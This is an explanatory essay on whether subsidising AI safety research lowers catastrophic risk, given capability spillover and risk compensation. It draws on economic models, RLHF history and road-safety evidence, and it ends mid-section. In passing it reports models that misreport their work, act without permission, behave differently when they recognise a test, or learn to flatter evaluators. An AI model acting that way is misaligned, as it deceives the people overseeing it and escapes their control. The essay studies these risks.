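# Safety subsidies when AI safety research also advances capabilities

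## What a safety subsidy is, and how safety research can speed AI development

A safety subsidy is money, computing power or a price cut that a third party provides to lower the cost of making AI systems safer. The third party is usually a government or a charitable foundation, but it can also be a company that sells computing power. The recipient may be a developer, meaning a company that trains large AI models, or a researcher outside these companies who studies how to make such models do what people intend and how to test them for dangerous behaviour.

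The argument for these subsidies is that developers should take more precautions if precautions cost less. But some safety research also increases capability, which is what an AI system can do. Lower safety costs may also lead a developer to build or release a more powerful system than it would otherwise have risked. A subsidy can therefore make a given system safer without reducing the overall risk of catastrophe, such as mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control over AI, and can even increase that risk.

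### Why developers spend too little on safety

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision that caused it. Pollution is the standard example. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes many potential harms from AI as externalities. The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gives the example of non-consensual intimate imagery. When someone uses an AI system to make sexual pictures of a real person without their consent, the victim suffers psychological and social harm, and little of the cost falls on the developer. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore spend less on prevention than if it also counted the victim's.

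Safety is also, in part, a public good. A public good is non-rivalrous (one person's use leaves no less for anyone else) and non-excludable (nobody can keep others from using it). For example, any number of developers can run a published test for whether a model will help its user build a biological weapon, and the people who paid for the test cannot stop rivals from using it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, argue that markets undersupply such work because the company that does it bears the cost while everybody shares the benefit, which gives each company a reason to wait for another to pay. Safety is not a perfect public good, since a developer can keep a safety technique secret, but the developer cannot limit the resulting drop in the risk of disaster to its own customers.

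Competition makes matters worse, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. The size of the resulting shortfall in safety spending is uncertain. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* found no direct studies of safety spending in the AI market, and based its concern on economic theory and evidence from other fields.

Companies still have some incentive to invest in safety, because some of that work pays for itself. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. In his example, the firms are travel agencies with customer chatbots. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about cancellations hurts the agency's reputation, so the agencies will pay more for a safer model. The provider's safety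 work helps all of them, but the provider collects only as much of that gain as it can negotiate in fees, so it may spend less than would be best for the industry as a whole. The agencies, by contrast, generally spend more than would maximise the industry's profit, because they compete with one another on safety. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks, where private incentives are probably weaker because most of the potential victims never bought the product and a company cannot pay damages on that scale.

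### The forms a subsidy can take

A third party can subsidize safety research by giving grants to outside researchers, supplying free or cheap computing power, granting tax relief, paying developers directly, or, if it is a government, running its own laboratory. The choice of subsidy matters because a developer can use some of them for capability work.

Subsidized computing power is the easiest form of safety subsidy to divert, since the same chips can make a model safer or more capable. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this problem formally. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between safety and performance, the paper's term for capability. The third party providing the subsidy can change the price of computing power but not how developers divide it. Economists call this a moral hazard, because the giver pays but can't control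 how the recipient uses the subsidy.

A direct payment without conditions has the same weakness. Earmarking is only a limited fix, because a developer that already planned to spend $10 million on safety can accept $10 million for that purpose, move its own money to capability work, and still show the funder honest accounts. Tax relief for safety spending has this problem too. Blomquist and colleagues also warn of "safety-washing", the use of safety language to describe advances in capability, and a tax credit would give developers a financial reason to do it.

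If the money goes to outside researchers or a public laboratory, the developer cannot divert it, but can still use the published results for any purpose. The developer can also stop doing work that the outsiders now do for it, which economists call crowding out. This happens in Tsoy's model, where each downstream firm aims for a certain level of safety and spends only enough to top up what the upstream provider supplies. Until the provider's work alone exceeds that level, every improvement upstream leads to an equal cut downstream, and the safety of the final product does not change.

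Funders can attach conditions to subsidies instead. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation* summarises later work by Jensen and the same two co-authors on two kinds of conditional subsidy. One covers only safety research, and the other goes to a developer only if an auditor certifies that its plans will reach a set level of safety. Both promote safety better than computing power that developers may use as they please, and the certified subsidy can do considerably better than the safety-only one. Certification makes diversion matter less, because the developer may spend the money however it wants as long as it delivers the promised safety. However, auditors would find this hard to certify, because computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

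### How RLHF makes a model safer and easier to sell

The standard example of safety research with commercial value is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A large language model begins as a "base model", which developers train to predict the next piece of text on web pages. That makes it good at continuing a document and unreliable at doing what a user asked. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to turn OpenAI's base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, some months before the company released ChatGPT. The procedure had three steps:

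1. Contractors wrote good answers to a sample of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This data set held about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked alternative answers to the same prompt. From rankings on about 33,000 prompts, the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer.
3. The language model produced answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores. This step needed no human labels.

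Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of an equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should come only from a text that the user supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect. The largest version's final training run used less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks at least, spending more on alignment was better value than training a larger model.

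Training on human rankings improves safety and usefulness together because the rankings do not separate them. A contractor may prefer an answer because it is more useful, more accurate, or less offensive. The reward model combines these qualities into a single score, so training the model to raise that score improves all of them. Many of the faults that make a base model unsafe in everyday use, such as inventing facts or ignoring instructions, also make it a poor product.

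The overlap between safety and capabilities research has limits. InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when they were harmful, and when told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 of the same size. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a deeper problem. RLHF rewards answers that people approve of, so training can favour answers that flatter or mislead the people judging them. The paper distinguishes RLHF as an engineering tool from RLHF as a strategy for aligning AI with human goals. Commercial success is good evidence that RLHF works as a tool, but much weaker evidence that it works as an alignment strategy.

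The safety tax, or alignment tax, is what a developer gives up in performance, time or money to make a system safe. RLHF also shows why this tax can be positive or negative. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike very roughly estimated that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. His team at OpenAI took about nine months to turn a base model into a product the first time, and about three once the data and code existed. InstructGPT also scored somewhat lower on standard tests of question answering and translation, though the team recovered most of the loss by mixing GPT-3's original training data back in. Yet most customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size, so the tax was negative in the respect they cared about.

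Not every safeguard has a negative tax. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with tighter restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had, and those rivals spread more widely, although Leike notes that the products also differed in other ways. A negative tax makes it harder to decide what to subsidise. Developers will gladly adopt the method, but they might have paid for it themselves, and they like it because it makes their systems more capable.

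### Three effects to keep apart

Capability spillover is the gain in capability that safety research produces directly, whether or not anyone intended it. The clearest example is the small InstructGPT model that beat a model more than a hundred times its size. Spillover doesn't require developers to change their plans, because the research makes the systems they already planned to build more useful.

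Risk compensation, which works through the developer's plans, means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. This can offset part of the safety gain, all of it, or more than all. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely cancelled out the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously, though several later studies found little or no such effect. AI developers have written something similar into policy. Under the version of OpenAI's safety framework that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, the company must halt work on a model with "critical" capabilities until its safeguards meet a set standard. If a funder pays for the safeguards, the halt ends sooner and the company goes ahead with a more dangerous model. That is how the policy should work, provided the safeguards cover the added danger. If they don't, the subsidy increases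 the overall risk.

Greater capability can also make safety harder or easier to achieve. The same edition of the report finds that models are increasingly likely to recognise a test and behave differently in it, which makes the results a less reliable guide to behaviour in real use. But capability can also help with safety. Leike expects developers to need AI assistance to judge answers on tasks too hard for people, and only a fairly capable model can give it. Jensen and colleagues represent the relation between capability and safety by a number, θ. With safety spending held constant, a 1% rise in performance lowers safety by about θ percent; if θ is negative, safety rises. This relation exists even without a subsidy, but θ determines how much safety a developer loses or gains when spillover and risk compensation add capability.

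People who argue about safety research often conflate these effects. The essay *When is AI safety research harmful* imagines a house-cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies. Nobody can sell such a robot, so research that removes the fault makes its deployment more likely. The research has improved the product, which is spillover, but it has also changed what the maker plans to release, which may be risk compensation. One way to separate the two is to hold the maker's plans fixed and ask what the research did to the robot, then consider how the plans change.

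Blomquist and colleagues' phrase "safety-capability paradox" can also cause confusion, because it covers both safety work that raises capability and safety work that cannot begin until capability is high enough. The first is a reason for funders to choose topics carefully, while the second suggests that some safety research has to wait for stronger models. Choosing topics is also difficult. Blomquist and colleagues list tools for auditing and explaining a model's behaviour among the work that can be clearly separated from capability, but they also warn that better interpretability, the study of how a model produces its outputs, could enable riskier applications.

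The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A funder can reduce spillover by paying for work that adds little to a product, such as incident-response protocols and shutdown mechanisms. This does much less to reduce risk compensation, because even a safety advance with no commercial use can still lead a developer to believe it is safe to go further. A legal limit on what developers may deploy would address that problem more directly.

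Suppose a developer's next system carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, and subsidised research would cut that to 6% if nothing else changed. The research also makes the system more capable, and because capability makes safety harder in this example, the risk rises back to 7%. The developer, reassured, then pushes the system further than it had planned, which raises the risk to 9%. Net risk, the probability of catastrophe after counting all these effects, has fallen by one percentage point instead of four. If the developer had pushed hard enough to reach 11%, the subsidy would have done harm even though every safety improvement it paid for was real. If capability had made safety easier, the spillover would have taken the risk below 6% before the developer responded. Judging an actual subsidy therefore requires evidence on whether net risk falls or rises once the three effects are added to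 the direct safety gain.

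## How one developer responds when safety gets cheaper

Even a developer with no rivals who sincerely wants to avoid catastrophe may respond to better safety research by taking more risk overall. In *Notes on risk compensation* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell built a small model to show when this happens and how strong the response can be.

### A model of one developer

In Trammell's model, a developer releases an AI system that either causes an existential catastrophe or turns out to be safe. People outside the company do an amount of safety work, S, which the developer takes as given. The developer then chooses C, the system's capability, which covers both how powerful the system is and how widely the company deploys it. The probability of survival is

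P = exp(−C/S)

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Survival becomes less likely as C rises and more likely as S rises. At C = 0 survival is certain, so C = 0 stands for the most capable system that carries no risk of catastrophe, and not necessarily for having no AI at all.

The developer gets a payoff of 0 if the catastrophe happens and C + k if it does not. One unit of C is whatever increase in capability makes the developer one unit better off. The constant k is how much better the developer considers life without the risky AI than a catastrophe. The developer therefore maximises

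(C + k) · exp(−C/S)

A small increase in C raises the payoff from survival at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k), and lowers the probability of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. The developer stops where these rates are equal, at C + k = S. This gives

C = S − k, and so P = exp(−(1 − k/S))

as long as S is greater than k. If S is smaller, even a slight risk costs more than it brings, and the developer stays at C = 0.

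The effect of safety work now depends on k. If k is positive, k/S shrinks as S grows, and the probability of survival falls. If k is zero, the probability of survival is 1/e, or about 0.37, however much safety work outsiders do. Safety work raises the probability of survival only if k is negative, meaning the developer considers life without advanced AI worse than the catastrophe. Trammell treats a positive k as the typical case. The table shows the results for k = 1, first with no limit on capability and then with a limit of 3.

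| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen, no limit | Probability of survival | Capability chosen, limit of 3 | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 3 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.39 | 3 | 0.86 |

The developer's response serves its own interests. With no limit on capability, its expected payoff rises from 1 at S = 1 to about 4.1 at S = 10, because its gain from the extra capability outweighs its loss from the extra danger. People with other priorities can lose. For someone who gains as much from capability but sets k at 5, the expected payoff falls from 5 to about 3.6 when S rises from 1 to 2.

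One commenter on the essay doubted that developers and safety researchers want such different things, and thought they disagreed mainly about how large the risk is. Trammell accepted that this could be the more important difference. His model can also represent an overoptimistic developer, such as one that believes outsiders have done twice as much safety work as they really have. With k = 1 and S = 2, this developer chooses a capability of 3 instead of 1, which lowers the probability of survival from 0.61 to 0.22. Doubling S to 4 lowers it further, to 0.17. This overconfidence makes the outcome worse at every level of S, but more safety work lowers the probability of survival with or without it.

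### Why safety work acts as a price cut on capability

Trammell compares the developer, who trades off capability against survival, to a shopper who divides a budget between carrots and potatoes. If S doubles, the developer can double C without changing the risk, because C/S stays the same. Safety work therefore lets the developer give up less survival for each gain in capability, just as a fall in the price of carrots lets the shopper give up fewer potatoes for each carrot.

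When carrots get cheaper, a shopper will probably buy more of them. Whether she buys more potatoes, fewer or the same number depends on how well one vegetable replaces the other. For the developer, capability is like the carrots and survival is like the potatoes. When k is zero, the developer uses the whole saving to get more capability and keeps survival the same. A positive k makes capability and survival closer substitutes, so cheaper capability leads the developer to choose less survival.

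Making a technology safer can increase the total number of accidents by leading people to use it much more, as happened in aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often per flight as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are today.

The result also holds for formulas other than the exponential one, whenever extra safety work lets the developer multiply its capability by some factor at the same risk. For example, if P = 1 − C²/S and k is zero, the developer chooses C = √(S/3), and the probability of survival is two-thirds for every value of S.

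This pattern does not hold for research that makes a moderately capable system much safer without doing anything for the stronger system the developer is holding back. Such research gives the developer little reason to release the stronger system, so Trammell recommends it, other things being equal. He also gives a reason to work on the stronger system instead. Developers already put more effort into systems that are close to release, so outside work on those systems is more likely to replace something the developer would have done anyway.

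### When the developer has little left to gain

With no limit on C, the developer can always gain by pushing further. In reality, extra capability costs money, and at some point it may add little. The last two columns of the table assume the developer gains nothing beyond C = 3, which makes the relation between safety work and survival U-shaped. Up to S = 4, safety work lowers the probability of survival as before. After that, the developer keeps C at 3 and all further safety work reduces the risk, so the probability of survival rises to 0.74 at S = 10 and 0.86 at S = 20.

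Aviation seems to have followed this curve. Once flying was safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly reduced crashes per flight, because airlines had little to gain from recklessness beyond slightly cheaper tickets and a few minutes saved. Trammell considers a sudden limit unrealistic and expects the developer's response to weaken gradually as the developer nears the most it could gain.

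Because of the U shape, a small safety subsidy can lower the probability of survival even when a larger one would raise it. In the example, raising S from 2 to 4 lowers the probability from 0.61 to 0.47, while raising it from 2 to 20 increases it to 0.86. A legal limit on capability has the same effect as a natural one. If regulators held C at 1, ten units of safety work would give a survival probability of 0.90. In this model, limits on deployment make safety subsidies more effective.

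### Who moves first, and who does the safety work

So far the developer has chosen its capability after seeing how much safety work outsiders have done. Suppose instead that it has already released a system with C = 1, based on two units of safety work, and cannot change it. If outsiders then add two more units, the probability of survival rises from 0.61 to 0.78. If the developer could respond, it would raise C to 3, and the probability would fall to 0.47.

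Real developers are somewhere in between, because they need time to build and release a stronger system. Until they do, the new safety work reduces the risk. Trammell therefore prefers safety work in areas where this delay is long. The delay also makes risk compensation hard to observe, since a researcher who sees no change in developers' behavior in the month after publishing a paper has learned little about its eventual effect.

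Trammell's main model also leaves out the developer's own safety work, which outside work can crowd out, as in Tsoy's model. Suppose a developer wants four units of safety work in total and would do all of it itself without a funder. The funder's first four units then only save the developer money, and S, C and the probability of survival stay the same. Any further units raise S, and the developer may respond by raising C. A small subsidy could therefore have no effect on the probability of survival, while a larger one could raise or lower it.

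### Whether AI developers are holding back

Trammell concludes that developers will typically cancel out the whole benefit of safety work, or more, under two conditions:

- The developer considers life without the system better than a catastrophe, so k is positive.
- The developer gets far less from its current systems than it would if safety were no concern.

The second condition is that the developer is choosing to move more slowly than it could. If it is already moving as fast as its money, chips and staff allow, cheaper safety cannot make it go much faster.

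A commenter on the essay argued that AI developers were not showing "meaningful restraint" and perhaps never would. In that case there would be no risk compensation, and safety work would simply reduce risk. The commenter added that much technical safety work also helps people agree on how large the risks are. Such agreement is valuable even if developers are holding back, because it makes the most optimistic one less likely to go ahead alone. Trammell agreed that there was not much restraint at the time, but saw a good chance that this would change as AI's benefits and risks both grew much larger.

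Events in 2026 suggest that the change has begun. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, *Wall Street Journal*, 28 September 2026) reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch by October. The model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest with users about what it had done. It also sometimes went ahead without permission or used outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said it would instead work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable.

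OpenAI gave up a more capable product for safety, which is the kind of restraint the model depends on. If subsidised research had fixed the product's faults in time, the company would probably have launched it. But customers also dislike an assistant that misreports its work, so the decision is only limited evidence that fear of catastrophe is holding developers back.

Two months later, Mills (2026) reported similar concerns in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, citing more than two dozen sources. Faisal (2026), summarizing her report in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models*, wrote that the unreleased systems were far more capable than anything the two companies had released. Staff were debating whether to keep such models for internal use, sell narrower products, or stop training more powerful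 ones.

The views of employees are not company policy, and a model that a company uses only internally can still be dangerous. But if developers are withholding their strongest systems because they cannot control them, a way to control those systems would let developers release a large amount of capability at once. The commenter's objection is therefore weaker than it was in 2024. Neither report shows how much more the companies would do if safety were no concern, or whether the companies' response would cancel out the whole benefit of a safety advance.

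### Evidence from road safety

Most measurements of risk compensation come from driving. According to the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), the US government required carmakers in the mid to late 1960s to fit seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman (1975) estimated statistically what the death rate would have been without the rules, and found that it matched the actual rate. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists died, which he attributed to riskier driving.

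This method depends heavily on the estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Many years later, in the Chicago Booth Review interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called the study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate to redo it. He added that his critics accept the basic theory but dispute the size of the effect. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) also used data over time and found some riskier driving, but the devices' direct benefit appeared to "swamp" it.

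Seat belt laws later allowed a better test, because US states adopted them in different years. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), studied all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. They found no statistically significant increase in deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, who get no protection from a seat belt but would die more often if belted drivers became careless. Among people in cars, each rise of one percentage point in seat belt use saved about 136 lives a year. They also explained why some earlier studies had found the opposite. People are more likely to wear a seat belt where driving is dangerous, so seat belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts do not make anyone drive worse.

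In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) repeated this analysis and extended it to 2019. Deaths in cars fell by 5–9% under laws that let the police stop drivers just for not wearing a seat belt. Most of their tests showed no increase in deaths among other road users. But when they gave more weight to larger states, three of four versions of the analysis showed more of these deaths after states moved from weaker to stricter enforcement.

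Anderson and colleagues found that the reduction in deaths from seat belt laws grew from about 5% in the first year to more than 8% after four years. If risk compensation had built up over those years as drivers noticed they were safer, the reduction should have shrunk, unless growing seat belt use offset it.

Drivers may respond more to other safety devices. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, cite their earlier finding, with Fred Mannering, that riskier driving appeared to offset the benefits of early airbags and antilock brakes. They also argue that most research on car safety cannot measure how drivers respond, because crash tests leave out drivers' decisions and police reports don't cover trips that ended safely. They have more confidence in comparisons across whole states, the method behind the seat belt results,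 though it can answer only a limited range of questions.

### Evidence from motor racing

Racing drivers have much more to gain from taking risks. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, studied NASCAR, the main American stock car racing series, where they could compare the same drivers on the same tracks as the cars became safer. According to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), their results for races from 1972 to 1993 showed that reckless driving rose by about 2% when cars became 10% safer. That was not enough to increase injuries. If each accident became 10% less likely to injure someone and the number of accidents rose by 2%, injuries would fall by about 8%. Sobel and Nesbit also looked separately at five drivers with long careers, who also had more accidents as their cars became safer.

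Pope and Tollison (2010) studied NASCAR's requirement that drivers wear a head and neck restraint. The rule almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, but accidents per race increased. According to the abstract of an early version, quoted in Perfect Substitute's *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR* (2009), the risk to spectators and pit crews also rose.

The largest effect comes from Formula One. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Trammell argues that racing drivers respond more than ordinary motorists because going slightly faster can win a race but saves a commuter only a few minutes. Racing drivers are therefore much further below the speed they would choose if safety were no concern.

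AI developers probably resemble racing drivers more than commuters, since a small lead in capability can be worth a great deal, especially when developers compete. But the driving studies can't be used to estimate how strongly AI developers would respond. Drivers see many crashes and can learn how well a safety device works, whereas developers have to guess how much a method reduces the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. Racing drivers also risk their own lives, while most victims of an AI catastrophe would be outsiders, as the spectators and pit crews were. The studies make some response by AI developers plausible but give little reason to assume that it will cancel the whole benefit.

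### Why a more capable developer might spend more on safety

In Trammell's main model, the developer does not choose its own safety spending. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026), an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, focuses on that choice. Better safety techniques let a developer get more safety for the same sacrifice of usefulness. A developer with a larger "safety budget" accepts a bigger sacrifice, which can range from adding safeguards to not releasing a model at all.

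If a developer keeps its safety budget the same, better safety techniques can only reduce the risk. Risk compensation occurs when the developer responds to them by cutting that budget, for instance by releasing a model it would otherwise have held back.

Redwood Research also argues that making a developer more capable can increase its safety budget. The argument applies to a developer that shares the safety advocate's values and beliefs but is under pressure, perhaps because a rival is a year behind and the developer thinks it would be disastrous if that rival caught up. If extra progress brings diminishing returns, a developer that is already progressing quickly loses less by giving some of it up. Suppose a safeguard slows all of a company's work by 20%. Over a year, the company would lose about two and a half months of progress, which would wipe out a two-month lead but leave most of a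 twelve-month one.

This is compatible with Trammell's results. In his model without a limit on capability, another unit is always worth as much as the last, so the developer keeps increasing it. Near a limit, the developer has little left to gain, and more safety work makes survival more likely. The results of the two models therefore both depend on how much the developer still values the next increase in capability.

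Redwood Research warns that its model works poorly when a developer adopts safety measures to satisfy somebody else. A company under pressure from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff will look for the cheapest way to satisfy them, which may not be the most effective way to reduce risk. A subsidy for the best technique might then change very little. Redwood therefore favours techniques that outsiders can check and that work even if the company is not sincerely trying.

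In principle, a legal limit on the yearly probability of an AI takeover would push companies towards the most effective measures, but Redwood Research considers such a rule implausible. The essay predicts that companies will impose a takeover risk of around 10% or 20% a year, and that governments that believed this would do something much more drastic than set a limit.

The link between capability and safety spending is also weaker than in the simple argument, because capability advances spread to other companies through products, new hires, casual conversations and hacking. When one developer becomes more capable, its rivals may soon become more capable too.

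## Race models: when cheaper inputs make competing developers safer

A developer with rivals has a stronger reason to turn a safety gain into capability, because the more capable system is more likely to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 it does not care who wins. If n teams choose without knowing anybody's capability, including their own, each chooses s = μ/(en), up to a maximum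 of 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the probability of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

A safety subsidy always helps in this race. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, point out that a higher μ means a team gives up a smaller proportion of its score for the same safety. A subsidy that halves this sacrifice therefore works like a doubling of μ, and takes two teams from s = 0.5 to full safety while each gives up as much of its score as before. But capability in this model is a matter of luck, so teams can't use the subsidy to increase it.

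### Cheaper computing power for every developer

Jensen and colleagues let developers buy both. Each developer purchases computing power at a price r per unit and splits it into X_p for performance and X_s for safety. The two production functions are

p = B · X_p^β

s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ)

where A and B measure how productive the developer is. An extra 1% of computing power for performance raises performance by about β percent, and an extra 1% for safety raises safety by about α percent. The last term is the safety tax, which grows with θ. Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so s = 4 means odds of four to one, or a probability of 80%.

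A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance:

q_i = p_i / (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n)

With one rival and twice that rival's performance, it wins two times in three. In the basic version every developer can cause a disaster, and σ is the probability that none of them does. Each developer then maximises

σ · q_i − (1 − σ) · d − r · (X_s + X_p)

The prize is worth 1, and d is the developer's loss from a disaster. In another version, only the winner's system can cause a disaster.

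To see what cheaper computing power does, substitute the first production function into the second:

s = (A / B^θ) · X_s^α · X_p^(−θβ)

If a developer multiplies both inputs by c, its safety changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). More computing power therefore raises safety only if θ is below α/β. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that a price cut raises safety under the same condition. (Their introduction reverses the condition, but their equations and formal claim match the version here.) The table shows the effect of doubling both inputs when α and β are both 0.5 and the developer starts with an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster.

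| θ | Change in the odds of avoiding disaster | New probability of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | × 1.68 | 87% |
| 0.5 | × 1.19 | 83% |
| 1 | × 1.00 | 80% |
| 1.5 | × 0.84 | 77% |

As a developer's odds improve in the model, the next unit of safety adds less to its chance of survival, so it moves some of its budget to performance instead of expanding both uses exactly in step. This makes the gain at θ = 0.5 smaller than in the table. When safety gets worse, the developer shifts budget toward safety, which makes the loss at θ = 1.5 smaller too, but neither effect changes sign.

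The subsidy's effect depends heavily on whether the developer can divert the subsidised computing power to performance. If a funder could make a developer double its safety computing without putting more into performance, the odds would improve by a factor of 1.41 for any θ. At θ = 1.5, the extra computing power that goes into performance accounts for the whole difference between 1.41 and 0.84.

Nobody knows whether real developers are above or below α/β. Experiments support the power law for performance, but Jensen and colleagues found far less research on how safety grows with computing power. They mention one encouraging result, that as language models got larger, helpful and harmless models improved at similar rates. But they think a significant trade-off between safety and performance is probably more likely.

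Their claims about the model are not theorems either. They let each simulated developer respond to the others' latest choices until none could gain by changing its choice, and repeated this for a finite set of parameter values. The scaling formula follows from algebra, but they checked the effect of a price cut on equilibrium safety only numerically, along with their results on subsidising a single developer.

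### Subsidising one developer

A funder may be able to subsidize computing power for one company but not for its rivals. A small subsidy can reduce safety for the reason already given, since the recipient buys more performance along with more safety. A very large subsidy increases safety. In the model, the probability of avoiding disaster approaches 1 as the recipient's price approaches zero, provided a disaster would harm the developers. The rivals can then hardly compete, so the recipient can stop worrying about performance and spend its nearly free computing power on safety.

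This result requires a prize of fixed size. Jensen and colleagues warn that, strictly speaking, it fails if developers want more capable AI for its own sake. In Trammell's model, for example, a single developer with no rivals keeps raising capability. The case for backing one company heavily therefore depends on whether a company with a large lead would be satisfied with the capability it had.

Suppose the subsidy only halves the recipient's price, and one developer gets twice as much performance as the other from the same computing power. Whether to help the leader depends on θ. When θ is low, both developers are willing to invest in safety. Helping the leader widens the gap and pushes the laggard to cut corners, so if either can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the laggard. When θ is high, both are reluctant to spend on safety. Narrowing the gap then intensifies the race, while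 helping the leader relieves some of the pressure on it. But at the highest values of θ that Jensen and colleagues plotted, the safest policy was to subsidise neither.

Subsidising the more cautious developer can backfire. Jensen and colleagues first define caution as a belief that safety is hard to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster and one developer thinks safety is trivially easy, subsidising its more worried rival is better. If their beliefs differ only somewhat, subsidising the cautious developer often makes things worse. And when every developer can cause a disaster, even a large difference in beliefs doesn't guarantee that the cautious one is the better recipient.

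Caution can also mean expecting a disaster to do more harm. Under this definition, it is better for many parameter values to subsidise the *less* cautious developer. Subsidising the more cautious one leaves its rival further behind, and the rival responds by cutting safety. If the less cautious developer gets the subsidy instead, it gains a lead that lets it be more careful, and the more cautious developer doesn't sacrifice as much safety to keep up. I would not want to choose a recipient on this basis.

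The direction of the effect also depends on how productive each developer is and what it pays for computing power, which a funder is unlikely to know.

### When competition uses up a safety breakthrough

Developers can divert cheap computing power to train a larger model, but they cannot do this with a published safety technique. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and three co-authors used their safety-performance tradeoff model to show how competition can still cancel the technique's benefit. The research group Modeling Cooperation turned the model into an interactive web app.

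The model starts from a curve that gives the highest performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A breakthrough that everyone learns about shifts the curve, so a system with the same performance is now safer. But each company can move along the new curve, accepting more risk in return for more performance, and it has to worry that its rivals will. In equilibrium this can cancel the whole safety gain, so that several years after the breakthrough, companies deploy much more capable systems that are just as dangerous as the old ones.

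This stops when companies reach what the model calls a performance boundary, where any further increase in performance is prohibitively expensive. They can then no longer trade extra safety for performance, so every safety improvement reduces risk. A series of small breakthroughs may therefore do nothing at first and start to help only after the cost of safety has fallen a long way. The model also implies that safety research helps most when companies are not safety-conscious, because reckless companies are already at the boundary.

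The total risk can even rise, but only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines the contest's winner. Modeling Cooperation calls this edge case "highly unlikely to apply in practice". Trammell's result for a single developer is more pessimistic, though it also depends on safety work helping at every level of capability.

A safety technique that also makes new kinds of AI system possible might move the boundary. Companies at the boundary could then push further, and some risk compensation would return. The model doesn't include this spillover, though Modeling Cooperation expects these companies to respond less than companies far from the boundary would.

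### How the number of developers changes the result

In the model of Jensen and colleagues, whether cheaper inputs help depends on the technology. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that it can depend instead on the number of competitors. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" if AGI arrives.

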